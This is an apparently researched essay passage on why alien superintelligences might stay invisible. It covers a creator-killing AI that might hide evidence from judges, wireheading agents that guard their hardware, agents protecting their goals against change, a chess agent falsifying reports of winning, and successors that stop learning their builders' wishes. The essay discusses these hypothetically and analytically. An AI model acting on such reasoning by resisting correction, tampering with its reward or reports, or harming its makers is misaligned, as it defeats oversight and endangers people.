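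Robin Hanson saw the difficulty long before Garrett's paper. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a LessWrong post about "unfriendly" AI, quotes his remark that the disaster ahead of us can't be an unfriendly super-AI "because that should be visible". Hanson does take future disasters seriously, but he thinks something other than an expanding AI would have to stop us. In *Beware future filters* (2010), he notes that we can see more than 10²⁰ stars and that none has produced a visible interstellar civilisation. If even a tenth of the filter, measured on a logarithmic scale, still lies ahead of us, we have less than a 1% chance of starting a wave of colonisation.

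Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, developed the argument in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. If people built an AI that went on to reshape the reachable universe, our star would have passed the entire Great Filter, even if nobody survived. Any earlier AI of this kind should already have reshaped our region of space. Grace concludes that if such an AI lies in our future, the whole filter must lie in our past.

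She adds a step that depends on the self-indication assumption (SIA), which makes a possible world more probable in proportion to the number of people in it whom you could be. Suppose two histories seem equally likely. In the first, a single civilisation reaches our stage. In the second, 1,000 civilisations of the same size reach it and all later fail. SIA makes the second history 1,000 times as probable as the first. No civilisation in the second history has set off an AI that spread, so our own chance of doing so is probably small.

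This step is more doubtful than the rest. Grace argues in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* that two rival rules also tend to favour larger filters ahead. One reader objected that SIA proves far too much, because it would also imply that each solar system should have had a long sequence of civilisations. The basic reply to Garrett doesn't need SIA, since it assumes only that the machine survives and has a use for resources.

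Garrett partly concedes the point. He writes that a post-biological civilisation would be especially well adapted to space and could spread through the galaxy, and he takes the absence of any such civilisation as further support for a filter. This works only if the filter also destroys the machines, as it does in his scenario where an AI in control of weapons starts a nuclear war that destroys both its makers and itself. This explains the silence better than his virus scenario does, but it leaves no superintelligence whose wants we could ask about. Such a war would also have to happen in nearly every civilisation, and Turchin and Denkenberger observe that some civilisations might unite before they invented nuclear weapons, and so never face a nuclear war.

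A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* suggested that unfriendly AI could still be the filter if AIs expand at almost the speed of light, because hardly anyone would see them coming. But at that speed, an AI that set out from anywhere in the Milky Way more than about 100,000 years ago would already be here, and Coacher's agent is supposed to be much older than that.

Another commenter found a gap in the argument. If the AI's goals don't require resources beyond its home system, we would see nothing. An AI that kills its creators and then stops would fit this description. *Beware general visible prey* (Hanson 2015) quotes Charles Stross, who points out that a future filter needs only to prevent colonisation, not to eliminate life. He compares it to space junk from too many careless launches blocking access to orbit. An AI that stopped after killing its creators would prevent colonisation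 completely, because it would have killed the only people who might have left.

Ivliev thinks that a civilisation with advanced AI and autonomous industry would find it hard to avoid sending out at least quiet probes. He gives several goals that would make this rational, including preserving life or knowledge, reducing the risk of extinction and keeping options open. An AI that killed its creators and then stopped has none of these goals, so his argument fails against it, though it works well against one that still has doubts.

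The same gap may be narrower for an AI that its builders meant to be kind. People who try to build a friendly AI are likely to give it a large task, such as making as many lives as possible go well, and the task could remain open-ended even if they specified it wrongly. If many civilisations had tried this and failed, we should see the results or not exist. Since we exist and see no such results, it seems that few civilisations got that far, that they succeeded, or that their failures were of a kind that doesn't spread. The lack of visible results tells us much less about weapons, which usually have narrower tasks.

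### How others might judge it

Before it turned on its makers, the machine might have considered how other civilisations would respond if they found out. They could decide to treat an AI according to how it had treated its creators. Even without wanting revenge, they would have a reason to do this, because an AI that killed its creators is unlikely to be safe for anyone else. A civilisation about to build a superintelligence might even broadcast a request that others adopt this rule, to give its own machine a reason to treat its creators well.

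Whether the rule works depends on what the AI wants and how secure it is. Suppose that an AI wants the whole galaxy, and that sparing its makers costs it a share *c* of the galaxy's resources and a chance *r* that they stop it. Let *p* be the chance that a judge exists who would learn of the killing, and *f* the share of the galaxy that the judge would then take away. Sparing them pays, roughly, if

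*p* × *f* > *c* + *r*.

One star in 250 billion is very little for the AI to give up. If the makers can't threaten it and a judge would take half the galaxy, a one-in-a-hundred-billion chance of a judge is enough to protect them. If they have a 1% chance of stopping the AI, the chance of a judge must be above 2%. The rule therefore protects the makers least in the early period, when they can still threaten the AI and it has the most to gain by killing them.

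None of this would restrain a creator-killer, because it wants only the deaths of its makers. Nobody could bribe it with half a galaxy or frighten it by threatening to take a galaxy away. It would also be unmoved by Turchin and Denkenberger's suggestion that if we decide not to kill aliens, aliens who reason as we do may decide not to kill us. It would care about a judge only if the judge could protect its makers or bring them back, and that would give it a reason to strike secretly and destroy every record of them.

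### What it would leave behind

A superintelligence that wanted only to destroy its creators, and stopped once they were gone, should leave one world where they used to live and perhaps an idle machine nearby. If it also had to prevent their return, the machine might still be patrolling that system and any colonies they had founded. We would expect nothing unusual around other stars.

The makers' world might not look dead from a distance. A virus that killed one species could leave forests, oceans and an oxygen atmosphere, so the planet would look like an ordinary living one through our telescopes. If it had weather and moving continents, they would erase the cities within a billion years. Ruins would last longer on an airless moon, which is why Turchin and Denkenberger recommend looking for alien remains on ours. The machine would be even harder to find. If it stayed on guard, it could use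 too little power for us to detect beside a star, and if it had switched itself off, it would give out no waste heat of its own.

Even if we found the machine, we might not be able to tell why its makers had died. Mark Bailey of the National Intelligence University, quoted in Al-Sibai's *Paper Claims AI May Be a Civilization-Destroying “Great Filter”*, writes that finding an artificial intelligence with no evidence of earlier biological intelligence "would certainly move the needle" towards AI as a filter. It would be weaker evidence that the machine wanted only to destroy its makers, who might have moved away, become machines themselves or died of something else. A paperclip maker that broke down early would also leave a similar scene. We would want signs that the machine had hunted its makers, such as wrecked shelters on several moons, and that it had taken nothing else.

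## The case that it needs little, or is waiting

An agent could stop early without having a murderous goal. A commenter on *If there IS alien super-inteligence in our own galaxy* imagined a machine built to make exactly a million paperclips, and thought it could finish with less than one star's worth of energy and then halt. It would need far less than that. A million one-gram paperclips weigh a tonne, and making a tonne of steel takes roughly 20 gigajoules, as much as human civilisation uses in a thousandth of a second. An agent with a goal this small, or one that wants a great deal but is in no hurry to get it, could be very old and still leave the sky looking natural.

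### Goals that can be finished

The paperclip machine stops only if it accepts some level of certainty that its count is right. Otherwise, doubt could keep it as busy as a creator-killer that never stops searching. Suppose it stops at 99.9999% certainty. If it only wanted to make the paperclips, it will probably break down in time, as an idle creator-killer would. If it wants a million paperclips to exist, it must keep itself in repair so it can replace the ones that rust, and this small job gives it a reason to keep existing.

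Another commenter imagined an agent with a more likely job of this kind. It has a few hundred small computers, looks after copies of the minds it was programmed to help, and spreads to other stars only for safety. The commenter asked why it should ever expand further if it doesn't favour making more people. If each of 10 billion minds used as much power as a human brain, about 20 watts, they would need 0.2 terawatts, a hundredth of what human civilisation uses now.

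A few words in its instructions could be all that separates this agent from a visible one. An agent told to "look after these people" has a bounded goal, but one told to "look after as many people as possible" has an open-ended goal and would want every star.

### An agent that rewards itself

Engineers train some AI systems with a reward signal, a number that goes up when the system does what they want. An agent that can modify itself might discover that it can set this number to its maximum directly, which researchers call wireheading. It wouldn't do this if its final goal were to make paperclips, because it would judge the change by how many paperclips would result. But if its final goal were the signal itself, it would make the change at once, and might then need only a small computer and a little power.

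Whether it would still guard that computer depends on whether it wants reward only now or over its whole life. If it wants only the highest possible reading now, it already has that and gains nothing by surviving. If it wants as much reward as possible over its life, it must live as long as it can. Suppose its hardware has a one-in-a-million chance of being destroyed each year, so it can expect about a million years of reward. A shield that halves the risk would raise that to about two million years.

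Most agents would eventually prefer to spend their resources on something other than protection, but this one has no other use for them. It would have a reason to keep adding armour and to watch for asteroids, and it might worry about any neighbour that could one day shut it down. This would be true even if it valued the near future more than the distant future. If it discounted later reward by 1% a year, removing the whole risk would still improve its prospects, though only by a hundredth of a per cent. It would stop only if the next precaution created more danger than it removed, for example by making the agent easier to find.

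The signal also needs a fixed maximum. If the agent can enlarge the memory that stores the signal's value, each extra binary digit doubles the highest possible value, so the agent always has a reason to add more memory. Builders who fixed the signal's range might have made their machine quiet without intending to.

### When more resources stop helping

Many goals can never be completed but still benefit less and less from extra resources. In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2026) suggests that advanced societies and superintelligences generally face such diminishing returns, and so may have no incentive to colonise whole galaxies.

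His definition of diminishing returns is stricter than the usual one in economics, where it is enough that each extra unit helps less than the last. He borrows from computer science, where a task is feasible if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, and turns this definition round. A benefit *f*(*x*) from *x* units of resources has diminishing returns if it grows more slowly than every root of *x*, which he writes as

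*f* ∈ *O*(*x*^(1/*n*)) for every *n*.

The *O* means that *f* eventually stays below some constant multiple of the function in brackets. A logarithm meets this condition, but a square root does not.

The stricter definition makes a large difference at the scale of a galaxy. Suppose an agent expands from one star to 250 billion. If its benefit grows as the number of stars to the power 0.99, which an economist would count as diminishing returns, the benefit is multiplied by 192 billion. If it grows as the square root, it is multiplied by 500,000. If the agent instead gains one unit each time its resources double, the entire galaxy adds about 38 units.

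Vallstrom also proves that a feasible amount of extra work can't make up for returns that diminish in his sense. Suppose the agent uses a further process *g*, which grows no faster than *x*^*k*, to amplify its results. Since *f* grows more slowly than every root, it eventually stays below a multiple of *x*^(1/*kn*), whatever *n* is. Raising this to the power *k* gives a multiple of *x*^(1/*n*), so the combined result still grows more slowly than every root. If *f* were a square root instead, squaring it would give back *x*, and the agent would again gain in proportion to what it puts in.

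Some of an agent's projects clearly have diminishing returns. If it has to try every combination of a set of switches, each additional switch doubles the work, and computers around every star in the galaxy would let it handle only 37 more switches than computers around one. Vallstrom's own example is an agent that wants to bring about some outcome and can make *n* independent attempts, each with probability *p* of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

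1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is one half, ten attempts give a 99.9% chance of success, and twenty leave less than a one-in-a-million chance of failure. Vallstrom calls these returns logarithmic, but they diminish even faster than that, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Calculating pi and making paperclips don't have diminishing returns. Twice as many computers, for example, can produce nearly twice as many digits of pi. Vallstrom's evidence that diminishing returns are common comes largely from people, whose well-being and satisfaction with life rise roughly with the logarithm of their income. We may be able to infer from this how much one person gains from a second planet, but not how much an agent gains if it can fill that planet with more people. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) points out that an agent that wanted happiness could use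 its resources to make as many very happy minds as possible. Total happiness would then grow in step with resources, even though each mind soon had enough.

An agent that would get only 38 more units from the galaxy still has a reason to take it unless something deters the agent. Vallstrom thinks a cooperative agent would want a good reason before doing anything with so large an impact, and he expects evolution to make superintelligences cooperative. Without that assumption, the deterrent has to be the resources required or the danger. Probes take very few resources, but the danger could be enough. If one star already gives the agent 1,000 units, the galaxy adds 3.8%, and a 4% risk of losing everything would outweigh that gain, whereas a paperclip maker would accept almost any risk for 250 billion times as many paperclips.

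### Prestige and contemplation

According to Ivliev, the astrophysicist Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that civilisations will become too complex for their members to manage and will hand more and more strategic decisions to AI. A rational AI would then see little point in expanding across the galaxy if the main motives were prestige and romance. Ivliev agrees about prestige but replies that what is rational depends on the goal, so an AI that rejected a galactic empire might still approve a small probe carrying an archive.

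Ivliev's reply is right, and the orthogonality thesis strengthens it. A superintelligence whose builders made prestige its final goal could pursue prestige with perfect rationality. Popov's argument therefore works best for a civilisation that keeps its own goals and takes an AI's advice on how to achieve them, and less well for an agent that acts on goals of its own.

In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio suggest that alien machines might be quiet because they will develop without natural selection. Natural selection rewards creatures that survive and compete, so we tend to imagine aliens as aggressive and expansionist. Rees and Livio think machines need not be either, and that they could last a billion years, perhaps leading "quiet, contemplative lives". They also say we won't be able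 to fathom the machines' motives, so they have little basis for calling contemplation likely.

They do remove one reason for expansion, the inherited urge to spread. But the argument from useful resources does not depend on that urge. An agent that wants to contemplate as much as possible has the same use for another star as one that wants to compute digits of pi. Vinn (2026) goes further than Rees and Livio in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, imagining an unlimited intellect that would not need technology because it would already have immortality, flawless memory and infinite perception. Coacher's agent, however, is a machine and needs matter for its memory.

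An agent devoted to contemplation has a reason to stay small if it wants to follow a single train of thought. A signal takes about three billionths of a second to travel between computers a metre apart, but ten years if they are ten light years apart. A mind spread over that distance would have to wait years whenever one end needed a result from the other.

### Turning inward

In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), the futurist John Smart explains the silence by proposing that a universal process of development guides all sufficiently advanced civilisations into "inner space". They move to ever denser and more efficient forms of computing and end up somewhere like a black hole, out of our sight. He expects civilisations that stay in ordinary space to be very rare "developmental failures". He thinks we might detect a brief broadcast or some subtle engineering from a young civilisation, but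 hardly ever anything from a mature one.

Smart draws an analogy with biological development. Identical twins differ in many small ways but pass through the same stages, as do two stars of the same type. In *The Goodness of the Universe*, Smart (2021) says more cautiously that advanced intelligence "may be" fated to go this way. But twins develop alike because they share their genes, whereas civilisations on different planets share only the laws of physics, which allow a machine to build outwards as well as inwards. The analogy therefore illustrates a common fate but gives little reason to expect one. This weakness matters less for Coacher's question, which requires only one agent to have turned inward.

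A dense agent would have trouble getting rid of heat because its surface is so small. By the formula for the Dyson shell, a computer with a radius of one kilometre running on the full power of the Sun would reach nearly 5 million degrees and shine brightly in X-rays. A dense agent must therefore use little power or find somewhere else to put the heat.

A large black hole would be a good place to dump waste heat. Sandberg and his co-authors note that the biggest ones are now far colder than the background radiation, the faint glow left over from the early universe. A black hole with the mass of a billion Suns has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ K. An agent that sent its waste heat into one could compute a great deal while emitting little that we could detect. It would therefore have a practical reason to go to the destination Smart proposes, even if no law of development leads it there.

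### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues propose that old civilisations took control of large regions long ago and are now mostly inactive until the universe cools. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the word for sleeping through a hot summer. The civilisation they describe is well coordinated and acts much like a single agent. It wants to do as much computation as possible, and it is waiting because it has worked out that it can do far more once the universe is cooler.

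The reason is Landauer's limit, the smallest amount of energy that a computer must turn into heat when it irreversibly changes one bit of information, for instance by erasing it. The limit is

*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings that take up the heat and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the computer can pass its heat to the background radiation, which is now at 2.7 K, the minimum falls to 2.6 × 10⁻²³.

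A computer can avoid most of this energy use by working reversibly. It keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to its original state, leaving nothing to erase. But it still has to clear new memory and correct the errors that heat and quantum effects introduce. Over very long times, these erasures would use up any finite store of energy.

As the universe expands, the background radiation cools, and each joule of energy can erase more bits. Sandberg and his co-authors calculate that the cooling continues for about 1.4 trillion years. After that, faint radiation caused by the accelerating expansion keeps the temperature at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. This is 10³⁰ times colder than today, so an agent that waited could in principle do 10³⁰ times as much computation with the same energy. By this reckoning, the mass of the Earth, if converted to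 energy then, would power more computation than the mass of the whole observable universe would if converted now.

The full gain is out of practical reach. The agent's own computers would warm it, so it would have to work extremely slowly. At the lowest temperatures, it would take 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure. Sandberg and colleagues consider it more realistic to run at a hundred-millionth of a kelvin. The background reaches that temperature in about 270 billion years, and an erasure then takes about 270 million times less energy than it does today. The agent would still gain enormously by waiting, and it wouldn't notice the delay if it switched itself off until then.

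But the sleeper would have to survive the delay. If it faced a constant risk of losing everything it owned, it would gain by waiting 270 billion years only if that risk were below about one in 14 billion a year. Sandberg and colleagues therefore expect it to leave automated guards in charge, with plenty of spares. The guards would keep out invaders and stop younger civilisations from damaging the sleeper's property, perhaps by forbidding them to launch self-replicating probes. We may not yet have done anything that would make the guards intervene.

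### Why it might not need to wait

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), Bennett, Hanson and Riedel accept Landauer's limit but deny that it is a reason to wait. They point out that when a computer erases a bit, it has to move entropy, or disorder, out of its memory and into something else. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the entropy must go into the background radiation. But the universe today is full of objects that can absorb it, because they are at different temperatures, and any collection of hot and cold objects has less entropy than the same objects would have at one temperature.

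Take two blocks, one at 400 K and one at 200 K, that each need 1,000 joules to warm by one degree. The agent connects them with an engine that produces work as heat flows from the hot block to the cold one. The work drives a machine that erases bits and puts their disorder into the cold block. This continues until both blocks are at 300 K. If nothing is wasted, the number of bits erased is

1,000 × ln(300² / (400 × 200)) / (*k* ln 2) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵.

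This calculation does not depend on the temperature of the sky. The agent can erase as many bits today as in a trillion years, so it loses nothing by starting now.

Waiting begins to pay only when no such differences are left. Suppose that the agent has brought everything it owns to 300 K and can now gain work only by letting heat escape into the sky. The number of bits it can erase is then proportional to

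*T*_R/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*_R/*T*),

where *T*_R is the temperature of its possessions and *T* that of the sky. With the sky at 2.7 K this comes to about 105, and with the sky at a hundred-millionth of a kelvin it comes to 30 billion. An agent in that position should certainly wait. Bennett and colleagues say, however, that it should first take control of all the matter it can reach. With even a little inert material, it could wall off some of the background radiation and use that as another store for disorder. On their account, the cooling of the sky is a further reason to expand.

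Their model is simple, and they acknowledge that the real background radiation might behave differently enough to undermine both arguments. If it doesn't, their reply implies that sleeping through the present age brings no reward. Waiting could still be rational for an agent that doesn't care when it computes, as long as whatever it is saving lasts. Stars lose their energy over time, but they allow that a powerful civilisation might store most of the universe's mass as dark matter, the invisible material that astronomers know only by its gravity, and convert it back when needed.

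### The fuel that stars are burning

An agent waiting in the Milky Way would be leaving the light of 250 billion stars unused. Sandberg and his co-authors think it would lose little by doing so. A star like the Sun radiates away only about 0.07% of its mass during its lifetime, so an agent that can convert matter completely into energy, perhaps with the help of black holes, would still have nearly all of the star's mass to use. If starlight were a larger loss, the agent would have a reason to put out the stars or enclose them, and we would see it doing so.

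This answer depends on technology that may be impossible. An agent that can get energy only from nuclear fusion is losing the fuel it wants to save. Even 0.07% of the matter in the galaxy's 250 billion stars is about 170 million stars' worth. The light the Sun gives off in its lifetime is equivalent to 1.35 × 10²⁷ kilograms, about 4,000 times the mass of Mercury, and Armstrong and Sandberg's robots would need only Mercury to build the collectors. An agent with a use for every joule should therefore collect the light unless storing the energy for so long would waste nearly all of it.

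It might also have other losses to prevent. Very heavy stars collapse into black holes, locking up about 2.5% of the material that forms stars. An agent that needed ordinary matter to build with could scatter dust through gas clouds so that they broke up into smaller stars. The dust would be hard to see, but we would notice a shortage of bright blue-white stars. Steering a galaxy away from a collision would be unmistakable, since it would take the light of 500 trillion Suns for a billion years. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that any sleeper near us either cares only about its own galaxy or cluster of galaxies, or doesn't mind if its possessions drift out of contact.

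The silence is harder to reconcile with an agent that is waiting than with one that needs little. An agent saving the galaxy's resources for later ought to care very much that stars are using them up, and it has had billions of years to act, whereas an agent satisfied with a few terawatts has no reason to care what the stars do.

### Whether it would still make backups

Even an agent that needs little has something to lose. Ivliev argues that it should insure itself. Let *p* be the chance that a disaster at one site destroys everything in the next billion years, *V* the value at stake, and *c* the cost of keeping backups elsewhere. The agent should make backups if

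*pV* > *c*.

Ivliev's probes need very little energy. A slow one carries as much as human civilisation uses in about two seconds. At 10% of light speed, the same probe would carry 100 times as much, or 4.5 × 10¹⁵ joules, which human civilisation uses in under four minutes. (Ivliev writes about 10¹⁵, which is less than his own formula gives.)

Suppose that an agent runs on 20 terawatts and values its survival as much as all the energy it will use in the next billion years, about 6.3 × 10²⁹ joules. Sending a slow probe would take less than one part in 10¹⁶ of that energy. For an agent with only one site, a backup would be worth sending even if the chance of disaster were one in 10¹⁵. Few agents could be that sure of their safety, given the risks from supernovae, ageing stars and their own design faults.

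By the same figures, the agent should stop at 53 sites, or at 43 if each probe took 1,000 times more resources. This assumes that each site has an even chance of being destroyed in a billion years and that the sites fail independently, so every new backup halves the chance of losing them all. Vallstrom's formula for repeated attempts applies here too, and the gains shrink just as quickly. Real disasters could strike several sites together, especially if all the copies shared a fault, so a sensible agent might want a few hundred, as the LessWrong commenter supposed.

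Ivliev expects far more, between a million and a billion machines within a few million years, so he thinks we should have found traces nearby. Insurance alone doesn't justify so many. If an agent put 53 copies around stars chosen at random, the chance that one of them orbits the Sun would be about one in 5 billion. Even a billion machines would cover only one star in 250. Ivliev also gives the agent goals such as studying and preserving life, so his probes would favour systems with living planets and be more likely to come here. An agent that only wants to stay safe has no particular reason to visit us.

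His argument does succeed against the claim that an inward-turning agent would leave nothing outside. He replies to Smart that concentrated computing is vulnerable to local disasters, and that an agent could devote nearly all its resources to its inner life and still put a tiny share into backups. It would refuse only if its risk were exactly zero or it placed no value on the long-term future. The same applies to Rees's contemplative machines and to the agents that Popov expects to scorn prestige. Sandberg's sleeper already keeps backups, and if it slowly adds more, so that their number grows as the logarithm of time, it can have some chance of lasting indefinitely, physics permitting.

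However, the main drawback of backups may be risk rather than energy use. They carry the same dangers as the colonies that Lane warns against, and one LessWrong commenter suggested that the makers might value unity too highly to spread out. If making backups increases the overall chance of disaster, the agent should stay in one place, no matter how little energy the probes need.

The argument does not apply to some goals. The paperclip machine that has finished and halted has nothing left at stake, so *V* is zero. *V* is also zero for an agent that wants only the highest reward signal at this moment. An agent that wants a high signal in its own particular hardware for as long as possible gains nothing from a copy elsewhere, though it would still devote heavy resources to protecting that hardware. Agents that put no value on their own future are unlikely to have lasted a billion years, so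 any agent that has lasted that long probably either has backups or has guarded a single site extremely well.

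## Whether its goals would survive a billion years of self-modification

Backups can keep a machine running, but each explanation of the silence so far also requires that its goals haven't changed. If an agent that protected living worlds had stopped caring about them after ten million years, it could have taken Earth apart before animals evolved. An agent that can rewrite its own program could change its final goals deliberately, by mistake, or because it had learned something new. Goal drift is any such change that the agent didn't intend.

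### Why it would protect its goals

Suppose an agent that wants paperclips considers rewriting itself to want staples. It can foresee that its later self would make staples, and it judges that future by its current goal, so it rejects the change. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent that loves books and meets a malicious arsonist who suggests it should want to burn them. If it agreed, it would spend the rest of its existence working against everything it now values. He therefore expects a self-improving agent to study itself closely before it changes anything, and to write its goals down explicitly so that later versions know what to serve.

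Writing the goals down may change them. Omohundro describes an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It would travel in circles, wasting energy and never improving its position. Among people, rivals find such inconsistencies and exploit them. An old superintelligence may have no rivals, but Omohundro thinks it would look for its own inconsistencies and remove them unless this took too many resources. To stop circling, it must give up one of the three preferences, and the preferences don't determine which. If an agent's goals started out muddled, they might therefore change a lot early on and very little afterwards.

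Omohundro allows that a few exceptional systems would want to change their goals, and his talk lists three. One is an agent whose goal refers to its own stored goal, for example to how long a certain number in its memory stays at zero. Another has a goal so long that storing it takes significant resources, so it deletes the parts it never expects to need. The third adds a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and shows this to an opponent to deter an attack. His later essay, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), adds agents that sell changes to their goals because they are poor, or accept changes in order to survive a defeat. Poverty, defeat and deterrence all require other agents, and an agent in hiding can't show anyone its desire for revenge. For a lone agent, the most realistic exception is deleting parts of its goal that later turn out to matter.

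### Which agents keep their goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows mathematically that whether an agent protects its goals depends on how it evaluates the future. At each step, the agent in the paper chooses an action in the world and the goal its next version will have. The goal gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and each score counts only γ times as much as the one before it, so the total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 if γ is 0.99.

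In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that gives a score of 1 whatever happens. Suppose it would average 0.6 a step if it kept playing properly, and would lose every game after the change. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, which would value the two options roughly as follows:

| Kind of agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later self to act on | Keep the goal | Change the goal |
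|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Makes no difference | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present goal | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Whatever goal it then has | 60 | 0 |

Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal. The hedonistic agent makes the change and, at worst, then cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, much like the agent in the last section that sets its own reward signal. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it doesn't realise that its later self would play differently, so it may wreck itself by accident.

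*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent wouldn't change its goal, but the proof relies on a rule that the agent modifies itself only for a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues later proved, without this rule, that even if a realistic agent breaks ties at random, every later version it actually becomes will serve the original goal as well as the original agent would have.

An agent that has been active for a billion years and still pursues anything complicated is probably realistic in this sense. A hedonistic agent would have given itself a trivial goal long ago, and an ignorant one would have had a very long time to damage itself. But the proof assumes that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its changes, so it doesn't rule out mistakes. It also doesn't rule out tampering with what the agent observes. For example, a chess-playing agent might keep its goal but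 rewrite the chessboard program to report that it had won.

The agent may also have fixed its goal too soon. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent meant to keep learning what its builders want would want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. If the alien agent was built this way, its present goal might be the unfinished version it had when it first became able to rewrite itself.

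Other builders might deliberately let the goals change. In *Metagoals Endowing*, Goertzel (2024) describes an open-ended intelligence as balancing its own survival against growth into forms its earlier versions could not have understood, and discusses "moderated goal evolution" as an alternative to strict stability. After a billion years of small, approved changes, an alien machine built this way might have goals its makers would not recognise, even though nothing had gone wrong.

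### Storing a goal

Radiation and wear can corrupt the memory that stores an agent's goal, even if the agent never chooses to change that goal. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that digital error correction could solve this problem, and that advanced AI could preserve a detailed set of values for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

Suppose that a goal takes a billion bits to write down, and that each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year. A single copy would pick up about 1,000 errors in its first year. Now suppose the agent keeps nine copies and once a year resets every bit to the value that most of them hold. An error lasts only if at least five copies of the same bit flip in the same year, which has a probability of about

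126 × (10⁻⁶)⁵ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸,

where 126 is the number of ways to choose five copies out of nine. Over a billion bits and a billion years, the chance of even one lasting error is about one in 8 billion. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so the agent shouldn't keep all nine where one explosion could destroy them.

An agent's goals might be spread through its whole program, as a person's values are spread through a brain, rather than stored in a separate file. Finnveden et al. suggest storing the entire mind. If a later version wasn't sure what the original would have wanted, it could switch the original on and ask.

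If the argument about error correction is right, accidental corruption is unlikely to make the agent's goals drift. Deliberate rewriting is a greater risk, because error correction will also preserve a mistake that the agent has approved. The stored original version can help only if the later version consults it, understands its answer and wants to obey.

### Trusting a successor

An agent that wants to rewrite itself safely needs to know that the new version will serve the same goal. The new version may rewrite itself too, so the agent must trust a line of successors. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* uses the phrase "tiling itself" for an agent that produces such a line. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out a difficulty for agents that rely on formal proof and named it the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

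Suppose the agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't check each of the successor's decisions in advance, or it wouldn't need a successor. It must prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same axioms, this amounts to proving that its own proofs are trustworthy.

Löb's theorem makes this impossible for a consistent agent. Suppose that the agent could prove, of some statement φ, "if I can prove φ, then φ is true". Consider a sentence *S* that reads "if I can prove *S*, then φ is true". Logicians know how to construct such self-referring sentences in any system that can do ordinary arithmetic. The theorem then follows in four steps:

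1. If the agent can prove *S*, it can also prove that it has proved *S*, and from these two facts it can prove φ.
2. It trusts its proofs about φ, so if it can prove φ, then φ is true.
3. Together, these steps show that if the agent can prove *S*, then φ is true. But this is exactly what *S* states, so the agent has now proved *S*.
4. Since it has proved *S*, φ follows.

The steps work for any φ, so an agent that could prove all its own proofs trustworthy could prove anything, including that 0 equals 1. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) restates the theorem, a proof system can prove that its proof of a statement would be trustworthy only if it can already prove that statement.

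The agent could give its successor weaker axioms, which it can prove trustworthy. But each generation would then be weaker than the last, and an agent that began with 1,000 layers of extra axioms would use them up after 1,000 generations. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), by the mathematician Nik Weaver, reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two endless sequences of agents in which each can justify switching on the next and no agent's reasoning falls below a fixed level of strength. The paper suggests another partial solution, which is to let the successor think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its program it may rewrite. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with research on tiling agents, similarly suggests studying AIs that leave a top level of their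 learning process fixed.

Another option is to change the kind of reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that most of the usual logics of knowledge and belief run into the same obstacle, and proposes two that avoid it. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a reasoner that makes estimates from the arguments it has found so far and revises those estimates when it finds more. Such a reasoner could plausibly trust itself, but nobody yet knows in enough detail how it would work.

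The Löbian obstacle doesn't show that goals will drift, because an agent that insists on proof may refuse a rewrite and keep its goals. An agent that accepts strong evidence instead can keep improving, but it takes a small risk each time. It may need few rewrites, though. If technology has a ceiling, the agent might make most of its changes in the first thousand years and have little reason to alter its reasoning in the following billion.

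### When a goal loses its meaning

An agent can keep its goal unchanged and still not know how to pursue it, if it discovers that the world differs from the model in which the goal was defined. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of what exists. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model. It needs some way to translate its goal into the new model before it can plan.

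De Blanc proposes a method for translating an agent's goal into a new model of the world and tests it on a very small case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand on the one at the right-hand end. It then learns there are five. De Blanc's program searches for a function φ from the states of the new model to those of the old, and another function back again, so that the two models' predictions of the results of actions and the agent's observations match as closely as possible. If *U* is the old goal, the agent can then evaluate a new state by translating it with φ and applying *U*.

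In the best result from ten runs, the new end squares match the old end squares. The new middle square has no exact counterpart, so the program maps it to the old second square with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The translated goal gives full value to the right-hand end and none to any other square, as most people would expect.

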